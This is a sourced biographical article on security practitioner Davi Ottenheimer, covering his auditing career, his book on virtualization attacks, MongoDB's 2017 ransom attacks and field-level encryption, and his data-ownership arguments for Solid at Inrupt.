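# Davi Ottenheimer: career in security, work at MongoDB and Inrupt, and public writing

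## Education, early career and the case for compliance

Davi Ottenheimer is an American security practitioner who has spent about three decades auditing, defending and writing about computer systems. He led product security at the database company MongoDB, where his team built a way to encrypt individual fields of a record. He then became vice president of trust and digital ethics at Inrupt, which Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, co-founded to give people control of their own data. Ottenheimer co-wrote a 2012 book on defending virtual machines and often speaks at security conferences. He runs a blog and a consultancy, both called flyingpenguin.

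Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data stay correct and nobody can secretly alter them. Availability means that the data and the systems that hold them are there when needed. Security professionals call any safeguard that serves one of these aims a "control", whether it is a lock, a written rule or a piece of software. For much of his early career, Ottenheimer's job was to assess other people's controls.

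### Kansas, London, Iowa, California

The account of Ottenheimer's early life comes almost entirely from him. In *CHANGEMAKERS*, a 2020 interview with the group All Tech Is Human, he described growing up in rural Kansas on a party line, a telephone line shared by several households. His parents told him it was wrong to listen to the neighbours' calls. At college he ran his own copper wire between dorm rooms and helped investigate other people's toll fraud on the lines. Around 1990 he spent 12 hours downloading and reassembling a 30-second video clip to show a political science professor that information warfare was about to move to a new medium, but the professor told him to do his homework.

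Ottenheimer took a BA in political science and philosophy at Macalester College in Minnesota, with an honours thesis on the ethics of military intervention, according to flyingpenguin's *About* page. He then applied to the London School of Economics to do political research, but the school offered him a place in history instead. His work for the MSc in international history dealt with disinformation and irregular warfare. He studied Orde Wingate, a British officer who practised both, and the British invasion of Ethiopia in 1940, which interested him as an example of taking over a large system without really owning it. His adviser encouraged him to pursue a career in technology.

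In the interview, he says he went "straight" from there to a California reseller of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers, where he took hardware and software apart for a living and pushed customers towards PCs and TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs. According to the biography on his site, in 1995 he was building and managing the control systems of the University of Iowa's Automated Telescope Facility on customised Linux machines. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the interview doesn't mention Iowa and neither account dates his degrees. The telescope work may have come before or after London.

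He calls the telescope the first robotic one on the internet in America and credits its invention to Afan Ottenheimer, with whom he had published a linguistics paper in 1986. His own account is the only source for the claim that it was the first.

### Putting the jobs in order

Ottenheimer's biographies group his employers by industry and give almost no dates. Flyingpenguin's long list of his talks and publications is more useful because nearly every entry has a month or year.

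| Employer | Business | Dated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Accounting and consulting | None, but the firm collapsed in 2002 |
| West Marine | Boating supplies | Two Retail Security Forum talks, November 2005 |
| Yahoo | Web portal | Patent entry, November 2006 |
| Barclays Global Investors | Fund management | None |
| ArcSight | Software that collects and analyses security logs | Webinars and papers, October 2008 to October 2009 |
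| K3DES | Payment-security assessment | White papers, March and June 2011; audit roundtable, May 2012 |
| VMware | Virtual machine software | Cloud engineering talk, January 2011; webinars and conference sessions through 2012 |
| EMC | Data storage | Talk on EMC and its sister companies, September 2014 |

The West Marine row is an inference, because a talk to retailers doesn't prove employment. The placement of Barclays Global Investors is close to a guess. K3DES and VMware clearly overlap, and some of the VMware entries are webinars in which he appeared as an outside auditor. He also names the bank Marshall & Ilsley, the University of California at Santa Cruz and a NASA research centre, but the list doesn't help to date them.

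The early entries in Ottenheimer's list of writing and talks show that he worked as an auditor before his retail years. He lists a 2000 guide to securing Linux for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation; a 2002 talk on auditing Windows 2000; and a 2003 talk on audits under Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on corporate accounts.

There is a little more evidence for the last two jobs. IANS's *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile from a research firm where he is on the faculty, describes him as leading security work for VMware's vCloud team and then starting a "Head of Trust" role at EMC. But much of the profile repeats his own biography, so it is weak corroboration.

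The outside evidence is better for 2009. Chuvakin (2009), a blog post by a fellow panellist, places Ottenheimer at a dinner discussion in Chicago on PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Ottenheimer's own list includes an executive roundtable on the same subject in March of that year, co-hosted by ArcSight, which is very likely the same event. Dark Reading's *ArcSight Joins PCI* (2008) reported that ArcSight had joined both the card industry's standards council and a trade body, the PCI Security Vendor Alliance, in January 2008. That could have led to the board seat Ottenheimer says he held at a "PCI Security Alliance", but this is conjecture.

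### Two claims about Yahoo

Ottenheimer's biography describes him as the "dedicated paranoid" at Yahoo, responsible for the safety of more than two billion users, though that figure is questionable. "Paranoids" was the affectionate name for Yahoo's security staff (Fortune, 2015).

Yahoo had more than 200 million active accounts in September 2006, according to Willison (2006) in *29th September 2006*. A few months later, Buelva (2007), in *Yahoo strengthens mobile strategy, eyes ‘mobile first’ users*, put the total at around 500 million users. Yahoo itself reported "hundreds of millions of users" in its *Form 10-K* for 2006, its annual report to American regulators. Two billion users would have been more than the whole internet had at the time, since the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2010), estimated that the number of internet users worldwide had doubled in five years and would pass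 two billion only in 2010.

Two billion is wrong as a count of the people who used Yahoo in 2006 or 2007. One guess is that the figure began as a count of phones within Yahoo's possible reach and became a count of users over years of retelling. Buelva's article also gives an industry estimate of about two billion mobile phones in the world at the time, and Yahoo's Connected Life group, which ran its mobile, broadband and digital home products, wanted to be on as many of them as it could. Ottenheimer attaches his claim to mobile, broadband and cable products. Counting accounts instead of people would also raise the total, since some accounts are dormant and some people have several, but getting from 500 million to two billion would take four accounts per user.

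Ottenheimer's patent claim is harder to settle. He says that in 2006 he patented "PIN login" for internet-connected devices, and his publications list includes "US Patent: Mobile Device Authentication", dated November 2006, with no number. *Mobile authentication framework* (Naaman and King, 2011), a Yahoo patent on much the same subject, describes a way to tie a mobile device to a web account by showing a unique code on the device. But its inventors are Mor Naaman and Simon P. King, and it was filed in October 2007 and issued in August 2011.

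Web searches turn up no patent naming Ottenheimer, though the patent office's register could still hold one. November 2006 may be the date of an application rather than a granted patent. Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Files For Several Patents* explains the difference. The office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so one from November 2006 would normally have appeared by mid-2008. Without a patent number, the evidence supports little more than the claim that Yahoo may have applied for a patent on his idea, and even that relies on his own account. The IANS profile repeats the claims about the patent and the two billion users but adds no evidence for either.

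### Auditing card data on shared machines

At K3DES, Ottenheimer worked as a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), an auditor approved by the card industry's standards council. QSAs judge whether organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data meet the industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Ottenheimer calls himself an early QSA. He also held the parallel qualification for assessing payment software.

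An assessor first determines the scope, which covers the machines that handle card numbers and any others connected to them. The slower step is checking each requirement. The assessor reads configurations, interviews staff, samples systems and records whether the requirement is in place. Most of the cost depends on the scope, because every machine in scope has to meet the standard. Companies therefore separate their card systems from everything else, a practice called segmentation. Ottenheimer gave two briefings on it in 2010.

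An assessor can more or less trace how physical servers are connected by following the cables, but this does not work for virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system. In a public cloud, these may belong to different customers, so a shop's payment server can share a processor and memory with a stranger's test website. Software on that computer separates them, and whoever administers the hypervisor may be able to copy the disk of any virtual machine running on it. The assessor has to decide whether the hypervisor, its management console and the other customers' virtual machines are in scope, and the cloud provider may be reluctant to allow an inspection. In 2012, Ottenheimer gave a talk on cloud providers' controls titled "Why the Big Secret?"

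In June 2011 the standards council published virtualization guidelines produced by a special interest group. Their basic scope rule is that a hypervisor is in scope if any virtual machine on it is. Ottenheimer lists the document among the standards he contributed to, but does not specify which part was his. That same month he listed a white paper on five mistakes in auditing virtual environments, from K3DES and HyTrust, a company that sold security software for those environments. A November 2010 paper set out a design for a PCI-compliant cloud with HyTrust, Cisco, Savvis and VMware. He was helping to write guidance, assessing companies against the standard behind it, and publishing with firms that sold ways to meet it, which gave him an unusually close view of the problem and some stake in how it was solved.

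### *Securing the Virtual Environment*

*Securing the Virtual Environment* (Ottenheimer and Wallace, 2012) came out of this period. It arranges most of its material by type of attack. Wiley published the 456-page book, with a DVD, in May 2012.

The first chapter introduces the cloud, the three aims of security and some working rules, such as denying access by default and never trusting input. The second covers attacks from outside and the question of who counts as an outsider once contractors and offshore staff have accounts. The third covers reconnaissance, which is how an intruder looks around without getting caught, works out what layers of virtualization lie underneath, and chooses when to act.

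Chapter 4, on denial of service, describes a weakness that arises because operators "overcommit" their hardware to save money. They allocate more memory or processing power to the virtual machines than the physical computer has, expecting that the machines won't all use it at once. An attacker who makes one machine use its full share can starve the others of resources without breaking into them.

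Chapter 5 covers ways of breaking out of a virtual machine under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and uses the spyware Duqu as a real example of compromise deep in an operating system. Elsewhere, Ottenheimer and Wallace discuss leaks, interception, the spread of infections, and side channels, in which an attacker infers a neighbour's secrets from its effects on shared hardware.

Readers are supposed to try the attacks themselves. A long appendix explains how to build a test lab from free or trial hypervisors, and the DVD supplies scripts and a ready-made attack machine. In a review for the IEEE newsletter *Cipher*, Austin (2012) told readers to work through that appendix first so they would have somewhere to run the exercises.

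One attack that Austin picked out is possible because a virtual server is stored as a file. A company that runs hundreds of virtual servers prepares one disk image, called the master or "gold" image, patches it, locks it down, and copies it whenever it needs another server. An intruder who gets write access to the storage where the image sits can open the file and swap one system program for a version with a back door. Nothing is running inside the image, so antivirus software installed there can't detect the change.

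From then on, every new server has the back door. A check that compares the servers with the master finds no difference. If staff notice something odd on one server and rebuild it from the master, they reinstall the back door.

Planting a doctored program is an old trick, as Austin pointed out, but its reach is new. It harms integrity first, and the intruder's next steps may also compromise confidentiality and availability. The defences are ordinary: restricting who can write to the image store, keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved image somewhere else, checking the image against it before each copy, and requiring someone to sign off on changes. Austin commended the authors for pairing technical controls with policy and process controls in this way.

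He had only minor complaints, finding "a few quirks in places" and noting that the examples rely mainly on open-source and VMware products and mention Microsoft's Hyper-V only occasionally. Ben Rothke, who reviewed the book for the RSA Conference's website, liked its insistence on understanding the attacker and thought the hypervisor chapter was perhaps the best. He compared the book with the US government's guide to virtualization security, which he thought was too short at 25 pages, and offered no real criticism of the book. Ottenheimer regularly spoke at the conference, a connection relevant to weighing the review.

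Four years after the book's publication, Kivisild (2016) reviewed it in *Book Review* for ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors. Kivisild called it an excellent primer but wrote that it did not go deeply into any particular cloud platform. Rothke had called it a highly technical guide, while Kivisild thought it would suit non-technical readers too. Both can be right, because the book explains the basics in its chapters and leaves the harder work to the lab.

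### What an audit is worth

Austin also advised reading chapter 10 first. The chapter is about compliance, and it challenges a saying popular with security people, that compliance is not security.

The saying is true but incomplete. A standard applies to thousands of organisations, so it cannot account for the specific threats each one faces. An assessor sees a sample of systems over a few weeks, within a scope that the client has worked hard to shrink. A company can also pass its assessment and switch off its logging a month later.

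Ottenheimer and Wallace don't deny any of this. In Austin's account, they begin with authority and say that compliance exists because someone with the power to enforce it has told a company to do certain things. Doing them doesn't guarantee protection that fits the company's own risks, but it draws on the experience of many organisations in the same line of business, so it is a sound place to start. They object to describing compliance with words such as "follow" and "accept", and prefer "achieving, meeting, exceeding".

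The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what a company would do without the standard. A large bank with its own risk analysts might well do better by ignoring the checklist and studying its own weaknesses. A chain of shops with two people in IT would more likely do very little, so the book's argument is strong for that company.

The argument is weaker on why companies would comply. If compliance rests on authority, it depends on what happens to companies that fall short. At the Chicago dinner in 2009, the panel agreed that breaches hurt companies but questioned whether they hurt enough. Chuvakin contrasted the retailer TJX, whose loss of card data barely showed in its accounts, with the card processor CardSystems, which was nearly ruined. A company that expects to fare like TJX can sensibly do the minimum, and a better choice of verbs won't persuade it to do more.

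Ottenheimer's more practical answer was to grade controls on a maturity scale. In *All posts by Davi Ottenheimer*, he wrote that he had used one in his consulting for more than ten years and thought it far better than pass or fail. At level 0 the control is undocumented. At level 1 it is documented, at level 2 the company applies it consistently, at level 3 someone has tested that it works, and at level 4 the company measures it. He argued that friction over compliance arises because companies often stop at level 1 while security firms look for evidence of level 3.

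The gold image illustrates this scale. A written rule that all servers must come from the approved image is level 1. Building every server that way is level 2, which a company could reach even if the image already contained the back door. The company learns whether it would detect an intruder only at level 3, when somebody deliberately alters a copy of the image to see whether an alarm goes off. PCI DSS already calls for monitoring changes to critical files, which is some help if the assessor asks about the stored image as well as the running servers.

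Ottenheimer liked the scale partly because he could tell a client that it had taken a first step and had a couple more to go, rather than that it had failed. That is kinder and probably keeps managers listening. But it also makes a control that does not yet work sound like progress, and a QSA filling in the official report still has to record whether the requirement is in place.

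## Product security at MongoDB

MongoDB sells a database that stores each record as a flexible document, whereas older databases use tables with fixed columns. In the All Tech Is Human interview, Ottenheimer said that "a very small database company" had asked him to help fix well-known security flaws that were harming millions of people. He didn't name the company, but he almost certainly meant MongoDB, because he went on to mention its stock market listing and the encryption feature he released there. "Very small" is a stretch, since tens of thousands of organisations were using MongoDB's software. He was leading product security there by September 2017, when attackers were wiping its users' databases for the second time that year.

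### The ransom attacks

KrebsOnSecurity (2017) explained in January that a MongoDB server with default settings could let anyone who reached it read, copy, overwrite or delete everything on it. Using those settings behind a company firewall was sloppy but not always dangerous. But many cloud hosts made it easy to install the database where anyone on the internet could reach it, according to Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*.

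Attackers found these servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They logged in without a password, deleted the databases and left a single file demanding payment. An alert from NYU reproduced a September note that asked for 0.15 bitcoin, worth about $650 at the time. Rival gangs overwrote one another's notes, so victims could not tell whom to pay, and hardly anyone who paid got files back. The researcher Victor Gevers found that the attackers had erased the data without keeping a copy.

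KrebsOnSecurity reported that at least 29,000 databases had been erased by 10 January 2017 and that more than 52,000 were open to the internet. For the whole first wave, SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* gives more than 33,000 erased databases and Paganini gives 45,000. By 2 September, the second wave had hit over 26,000 in less than a week. Gevers and other volunteers kept a spreadsheet whose total had by then reached nearly 76,000, but this was probably a count of attacks. Some owners restored their data without securing the database and lost it again, so the number of separate victims must be lower.

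Ottenheimer responded on 8 September in a post on MongoDB's blog. He wrote that the new wave had hit new targets but involved no new risk, because the victims had put servers on the internet with no password on the administrator account. He also described a change to the default settings that would make every new installation listen only on "localhost", the address a computer uses to reach itself, and so accept no connections from other machines. MongoDB's most popular Linux packages had used this setting since version 2.6. The company built it into the server itself starting with development version 3.5.7, and production users got the change in version 3.6 that December.

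The new default protects someone who installs the database and forgets about it. Most real applications run on a different machine from their database, so their owners have to turn networking on, and MongoDB does not then require a password. "We can't help you at that point," MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, told TNW in *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). The change also did not reach servers that nobody updated, and Gevers said about 78 percent of the exposed hosts were running versions with known vulnerabilities.

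Ottenheimer announced the change, but his post doesn't show that he originated it. Part of it was already in place, and Gevers had long been asking for safer defaults.

The attacks have continued on a smaller scale. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers exploit unsecured MongoDB instances to wipe data and demand ransom*, reported that the security firm Flare had found 3,100 servers without proper access controls, and that attackers had already wiped 1,416 of them. The count was 52,000 in 2017. The two surveys may have used different methods, but the decline is probably real, and safer defaults and years of bad publicity are likely causes.

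### Encrypting a field before it leaves the application

Blocking outside access does not protect data from the people who run the server. MongoDB could already encrypt data on the network and on disk, but a running server has to decrypt data before working on it. The keys usually sit on the same server, so whoever controls it can read everything (The Hacker News, 2019). In the conference talk *Bringing usable crypto to 7 million developers*, MongoDB's Kenn White (2020) lists the parties a customer therefore has to trust, including the database operator, the system administrator, the cloud provider and the host running the hypervisor, the machine that had troubled Ottenheimer as an auditor.

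MongoDB responded with client-side field-level encryption, which encrypts chosen fields of a record in the application, so the database server never holds the readable values or a usable key. The company announced the feature in June 2019 with version 4.2 and made it generally available that December.

A hospital record might contain a patient number, ward, Social Security number and diagnosis. The developer has used a configuration file to mark the last two fields for encryption.

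1. A nurse enters the record. The hospital's application passes it to the driver, the MongoDB library that sends an application's commands to the database.
2. The driver checks the command against the configuration and finds the two marked fields.
3. The driver fetches the keys for those fields. The database stores these keys only in encrypted form, and an outside key manager, such as Amazon's, holds the master key that unlocks them. The unlocked keys stay in the application server's memory and never go to disk.
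4. The driver encrypts the two values and sends the record. The server stores two strings of meaningless bytes beside a readable patient number and ward.
5. When a doctor opens the record, the server returns it as stored, and the driver decrypts the two fields for the application to display.

| Person | Patient number and ward | Social Security number and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor using the application | Readable | Readable |
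| Database administrator | Readable | Meaningless bytes |
| Thief with the administrator's credentials | Readable | Meaningless bytes |
| Thief with the nurse's login | Readable | Readable, as far as the nurse's own access goes |

With field-level encryption, an administrator can still start, stop, tune and upgrade the database, and the marked fields appear in the server's logs as encrypted bytes. A thief with administrator credentials can still delete records. The encryption would have kept the 2017 attackers from reading the marked fields, but it would not have restored the databases they erased. In Duo's *MongoDB Moves Encryption Out of the Server*, Ottenheimer called it "a form of 'defense-in-depth'" and said that administrators still had to protect their servers.

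The design also makes it easier to erase data. If each patient has a separate key, the hospital can make a patient's encrypted fields unreadable everywhere, including in old backups, by destroying that patient's key. White recommended this for requests under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Ottenheimer told Tech Monitor that without the GDPR, "I don't think we'd be talking here today about encryption."

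### What it costs the customer

The server cannot sort the diagnoses or pick out those that contain the word "diabetes". MongoDB's *Encrypt Fields* notes that the server can find exact matches if the developer chooses deterministic encryption, which always produces the same bytes from the same value and key. To look up a Social Security number, the driver encrypts the number and the server searches for the result. But if 300 patients share a diagnosis, an administrator sees the same bytes 300 times and can guess that they stand for a common illness. Social Security numbers don't repeat, so they suit deterministic encryption better.

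Customers have to manage their own encryption keys, and a hospital that loses a key loses the data encrypted with it. In MongoDB's own tests, read-heavy workloads ran 5 to 10 percent slower with field-level encryption (Creative Collaboration, *MongoDB's field-level encryption protects private data*, 2020). According to the same article, the application server still handles readable data, so its administrators can see data that is hidden from the database's administrators.

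The customer also has to trust the code that decides what to encrypt. In August 2024, long after Ottenheimer had left, MongoDB patched a bug in that code. In certain complex queries, the bug could send the values of encrypted fields to the server as plain text, although the affected queries failed without returning or writing any records.

Some programmers saw no need for the feature. In the comments on *MongoDB Offers Field Level Encryption* (2019), a post on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, one reader asked why the database needed to be involved, since an application could encrypt a value and store the result in any database. Another said they had been doing this for decades.

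They were right that it was possible, but White replied that most developers wouldn't do it. Before this, a developer who wanted client-side encryption got a toolkit, had to rewrite the application's queries to use it, and then couldn't search the database. White's team wanted developers to create a key, change a setting and carry on as before. This required moving the code that interprets queries from the server into the drivers for a dozen programming languages. White said the encryption itself was only about 5 percent of the work.

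That is a good answer for paying customers, but a weaker one for users of the free edition, who got only the manual version, in which the developer writes the encryption call for each field. Hackett (2019) reports in *Leaky Databases Are a Scourge. MongoDB Is Doing Something About It* that most of the accidental leaks had come from outdated copies of the free edition. The people most likely to leave a database open therefore got the version that took more effort. The early adopters were organisations with plenty of engineers, including government agencies, large pharmacies and insurers, and Apervita, which handled data for more than 2,000 hospitals.

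### Who built it

Ottenheimer says he agreed to join MongoDB on condition that it let him "drive" field-level encryption into the product. He is the only source for this condition, but the timing is consistent with his account. By June 2019 MongoDB's engineers had spent two years on the feature, so they began at about the time he first appears at the company.

White led the applied encryption engineering, according to his speaker biography. Tech Monitor reported 16 developers on the project in 2019, and White said in a talk the following January that there were more than 24 engineers. In the closing credits, he thanked 29 people by first name, including "Davi". On this evidence, Ottenheimer was the executive who pushed for the feature and spoke for it in public, while White and the engineers worked out how to build it.

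Outside cryptographers then checked the design. Polhemus (2019) reported in *Kamara And Moataz Work With MongoDB To Analyze Its End-To-End Encryption* that MongoDB asked Seny Kamara and Tarik Moataz of Brown University, specialists in searching encrypted data, to analyze it. Kenny Paterson of ETH Zurich and Jean-Philippe Aumasson of the security firm Teserakt also took part. Tech Monitor lists Kamara and Aroki Systems as separate reviewers, but Kamara and Moataz founded Aroki.

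MongoDB's competitor Couchbase offered field-level encryption a year before MongoDB did, although Duo described MongoDB as the first database company of its kind to offer it.

MongoDB appointed its first chief information security officer, Lena Smart, in March 2019 from the financial trading firm Tradeweb. Smart was responsible for the security of the whole business, while Ottenheimer's job was the security of the software MongoDB sold. Hackett names Ottenheimer and White as important earlier hires, and quotes a company spokesman's admission that MongoDB had "struggled in its early years to find the right balance with security".

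### Queryable Encryption, after his departure

Ottenheimer left MongoDB for Inrupt after the release of field-level encryption. In June 2022, about two years after he left, MongoDB previewed the successor to field-level encryption, Queryable Encryption, which the company's Cryptography Research Group developed.

Queryable Encryption hides repetition by encrypting every value differently, so 300 patients with the same diagnosis produce 300 different strings of bytes. The server can no longer find a diagnosis by comparing bytes, so the system also stores encrypted index entries. For each search, the driver uses the key to make a token that lets the server find the matching entries without seeing the search term.

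*Security Analysis of MongoDB Queryable Encryption* (Gui, Paterson and Tang, 2023) described a way around this protection. The database's logs retained statistical traces of the searches and the data. A thief who obtained a single snapshot of the server could extract those traces and compare them with another dataset that had a similar distribution, such as another hospital's records. The comparison could reveal what people had searched for and what the database contained. Paterson was the cryptographer who had reviewed the earlier feature for MongoDB.

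The finding is serious because the encryption is meant to protect data from a thief who has a copy of the server. However, the attack needs the second dataset, which is probably easy to find for surnames or diagnoses and much harder to find for identity numbers. The ETH Zurich team studied the system that MongoDB had released in 2022. Exact-match searches became ready for production only with version 7.0, according to Braund and Borkar in *MongoDB Announces Queryable Encryption with Equality Query Type Support*, so the team's result doesn't establish how well later versions resist the attack.

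MongoDB has since added searches over ranges, such as between two dates. In September 2025 it previewed searches for part of a text (MongoDB, 2025). A hospital could, for example, look for "diabetes" inside an encrypted diagnosis or find a patient by the last digits of an identity number. These searches became generally available with version 9.0, which was out by October 2026. Groenewold (2026), in *MongoDB 9.0*, saw no feature in the release that would fundamentally change how people run the database, though he was writing for Percona, which sells a competing version.

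The final version of the text searches can't search data encrypted for the preview, so customers who used the preview must encrypt their data again to search it. MongoDB advises them to start from an unencrypted copy if they have one. Otherwise they must decrypt the old records through a driver, save them locally and load them into a new encrypted collection, which leaves a readable copy on disk until somebody deletes it.

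## Trust and digital ethics at Inrupt

Ottenheimer says Bruce Schneier recruited him to Inrupt. The two had known each other since at least 2012, when they interviewed each other about their new books at a security conference in Europe, according to flyingpenguin's list of talks. Schneier joined Inrupt as chief of security architecture in the summer of 2019, but didn't say so publicly until February 2020, when he published *Inrupt, Tim Berners-Lee's Solid, and Me*.

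Ottenheimer probably followed within months. MongoDB still employed him in June 2019, and that October he gave a keynote, "An Introduction to Solid", at a conference of IT auditors in San Francisco. In *Davi Ottenheimer, Inrupt*, a February 2021 episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, he said he had been at Inrupt "almost two years", though he had still been at MongoDB 20 months earlier. If he stayed at MongoDB until the general release of field-level encryption in December 2019, he gave the keynote while still working there.

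Inrupt (2025) introduced Ottenheimer and Schneier on a page about its new leaders. The page is now dated 3 July 2025, but its text describes the company's early hires and must be about five years older. Ottenheimer had already held the same title, vice president of trust and digital ethics, at MongoDB.

He almost certainly still holds the post. Inrupt's *Press & events* page listed him under that title in March 2026, and his IANS profile did in August. The profile also lists him as advising Accenture and Anjuna Security and running flyingpenguin, so Inrupt may not take up all his time.

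### Pods, web identities and a game of chess

Berners-Lee began Solid with a team at MIT and co-founded Inrupt in 2017 to support its commercial use, according to the Open Data Institute's *Solid's next chapter*. The institute, a British non-profit, took over stewardship of Solid in 2024. Schneier called Inrupt "the Red Hat of Solid", after the company that built a business on free Linux software.

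Solid is a set of web standards that separates people's data from the applications that use it. The data sit in a pod, a personal online data store, and the pod's owner decides which people and applications may read or write there. The owner has a WebID, a web address that identifies them. When an application requests a file, the pod's server checks who is making the request and the rules attached to that file. Rules might let Alice read a document and Bob add to a folder. The rules stay with the data, so they apply whichever application makes the request.

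In the podcast, Ottenheimer gave the example of a chess game in which each player's moves are stored in that player's own pod. If the players tire of the application, they can install another one, give it permission to read both pods, and continue from the same position or replay the whole game. An ordinary chess website would keep the record of the game on the company's servers, and the players could take it elsewhere only if the company let them.

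For this to work, both applications have to use the same notation for moves, so developers must agree on data formats as well as access rules. Each player also holds only their own moves, so if one later withdraws permission, the other can no longer see the full game.

Schneier expected most people to hire a company, perhaps even Google, to run their pod rather than run it at home, and he compared moving a pod to taking a phone number to a new carrier. Ottenheimer expected much the same in his 2020 interview, although he builds his own Linux kernels and clearly liked the idea of off-grid pods.

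In that interview, he described his daily work as developing "trust concepts" for the specification and protocols, securing Inrupt's products and services, and talking to organisations that wanted to use them. He also said he got up wondering whether his toothbrush could send its data to his pod. Inrupt said he would help develop standards for decentralisation "with ethics at their core". Neither he nor Inrupt names any part of the specification he wrote, so his contribution to Solid is harder to judge than his part in field-level encryption.

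### Who owns a footstep?

Ottenheimer's case for Solid begins with the idea that the data people generate represent them. In the podcast, he objected to schools that would put fitness trackers on students playing basketball and make money from the data. He argued that a school doesn't claim to own a student's essay just because she typed it on a computer, so it shouldn't own her footsteps just because a machine recorded them.

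He then argues that holding such data gives a company power over the people it represents. The company decides who sees the data and what picture of a person it gives them, and it can make leaving difficult. He thinks unusual financial conditions led the web to become centralised. After the dot-com crash and again after the mortgage crisis, investors favoured the few large technology firms that had survived. He rejects the idea that these firms are natural monopolies and regards their dominance as a mistake that people can correct. But he underrates a simpler cause of centralisation, that people join the network their friends already use.

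Ottenheimer concludes that people should control their own data. He wants "an off button and a reset button for big data" and what he calls a right to be understood. For example, someone who shops for pink couches for his father should be able to tell the shop that he doesn't like pink himself.

But people don't own something just because it represents them. The subject of a biography, for example, doesn't own the biography. The student wrote the essay, while the school may have bought the tracker and recorded the footsteps.

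Ethan Zuckerman, the podcast's host and a scholar of the internet, raised a similar difficulty. A basketball player's steps are partly responses to the other players, so they might have some claim to the data, as might whoever provides the court. He returned to an earlier example of three musicians who each keep their track in their own pod, and added an AI saxophonist to the band. He thought ownership would get very complicated.

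Ottenheimer agreed. He said a sensor in the court might belong to the school, while a sensor on the player might belong to the player. He described a case in which police took the data recorder from a wrecked car a year after the crash, and the judge treated its braking data as public because anyone can see a brake light. Divorcing couples, he said, would have to divide data they had made together. "This is something that courts are going to solve," he said, and different societies would solve it differently. He said Solid had the advantage of being able to represent two people separately or together.

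That answer is sensible, but it weakens his conclusion. If courts decide who owns a footstep, Solid can carry out their decision but can't show that the footstep belonged to the player all along. Developers also have to choose a default before any court rules, as the chess application does by giving each move to the player who made it.

Zuckerman also worried that Solid needs much more complicated permissions than people are used to. Ottenheimer replied that people can choose how much control they want. He said some want to type in a box and click send, while others won't publish a word on a server they didn't build. The same person might want total control at work and no decisions when playing football.

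This doesn't settle what the people at the easy end would gain. A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that more than 90 percent of users would keep clicking until the application worked, and that big companies would end up managing their pods. Schneier thought this was "largely correct" but hoped for smaller benefits, such as letting users choose a pod provider whose interests were closer to their own.

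Another reader asked how a pod would stop a company from selling data it had permission to read. Schneier answered, "It does not solve that problem at all." Ottenheimer's off button can therefore stop future access, but a company that has already copied the data still has the copy unless a law or contract makes the company delete it.

### Slavery and the telephone

Ottenheimer made the argument in much stronger terms in the 2020 interview, saying that large platforms own people's "digital bodies" and that this becomes a form of human trafficking. He compared Facebook's handling of data and its drive to expand with American slave plantations of the 1850s. In a December 2019 talk, he called decentralising the web possibly "the civil rights battle of our time".

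In his presentations, Ottenheimer says that a woman invented the cotton gin to end slavery, but that it led to the rape of enslaved women and forced births on a larger scale. The gin did make cotton far more profitable and helped slavery spread across the American South. The story of its invention is much less certain, because Eli Whitney held the patent and the claim that his host, Catharine Greene, gave him the idea rests on later accounts. There is no good evidence that either of them meant to end slavery.

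The history does support the modest point that a labour-saving or liberating invention can strengthen whoever already has power. Ottenheimer thinks this happened with the web. But he could make that point without invoking slavery, and the comparison goes wrong when he extends it to users. A person whose data Facebook holds is free to close the account, whereas an enslaved person faced violence, forced labour and the sale of her children.

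The analogy also fits Solid badly. Abolition made it illegal to own a person, rather than giving enslaved people more control over the terms of their sale. If personal data were part of a person's body, the natural remedy would be to ban the trade in that data, whereas Solid gives people a more convenient way to share it.

In the same interview, he made a better comparison, to the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which American regulators ruled that customers could connect other companies' devices to the telephone network. Like Solid, the ruling let people keep using a large network without accepting everything its owner wanted to sell them. But Solid is a voluntary standard, while the Carterfone decision and the Emancipation Proclamation, which he mentioned alongside it, were government orders.

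Large platforms have little reason to voluntarily give up control of users' data, because that control makes it hard for users to leave and helps sell advertising. Schneier conceded in 2020 that Facebook and similar companies would probably be "late adopters". He expected more interest from their smaller competitors and from conventional businesses that had begun to see large customer databases as a liability.

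Inrupt pursued big institutions. Zuckerman asked why a company that wanted to help individuals was approaching the Indian railways and Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ottenheimer replied that the railway had to move a billion people and that he would not live long enough to reach them one by one. Working through institutions is a practical way around the platforms, but it means that an institution, rather than the individual, usually decides whether a pod is available.

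### The case from identity

By 2025 Ottenheimer was emphasizing errors in people's data more than who owned it. That July, Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025) argued in *The Return to Identity-First Architecture* that the hundreds of profiles companies keep on each person are often wrong as well as intrusive. A profile might, for example, describe somebody as a teenager with three teenage children. They cited a 2019 audit in which at least 40 percent of the attributes from data brokers were "not at all" accurate. When the journalist Julia Angwin corrected her records with the major brokers, many of the errors returned within six months.

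They overstated the legal gap by writing that nothing protects the integrity of data. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and the two men went on to discuss rights of correction. They argued more convincingly that such rights don't work well when the same error appears in many databases.

They get one of their examples wrong, the 2020 police killing of Breonna Taylor in Louisville. They wrote that bad data sent police to the wrong house, but the warrant listed her address. A former detective pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to falsify the sworn statement behind the warrant, which a personal data store would not have prevented.

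Their remedy is to keep one authoritative copy in a store the person controls, which they call a data wallet. A patient's wallet would hold her whole medical history, and each doctor would cryptographically sign the entries they wrote. She could give a cardiologist temporary access to her heart records and little else. The cardiologist would add findings to the wallet, and the patient would keep them if she changed doctors.

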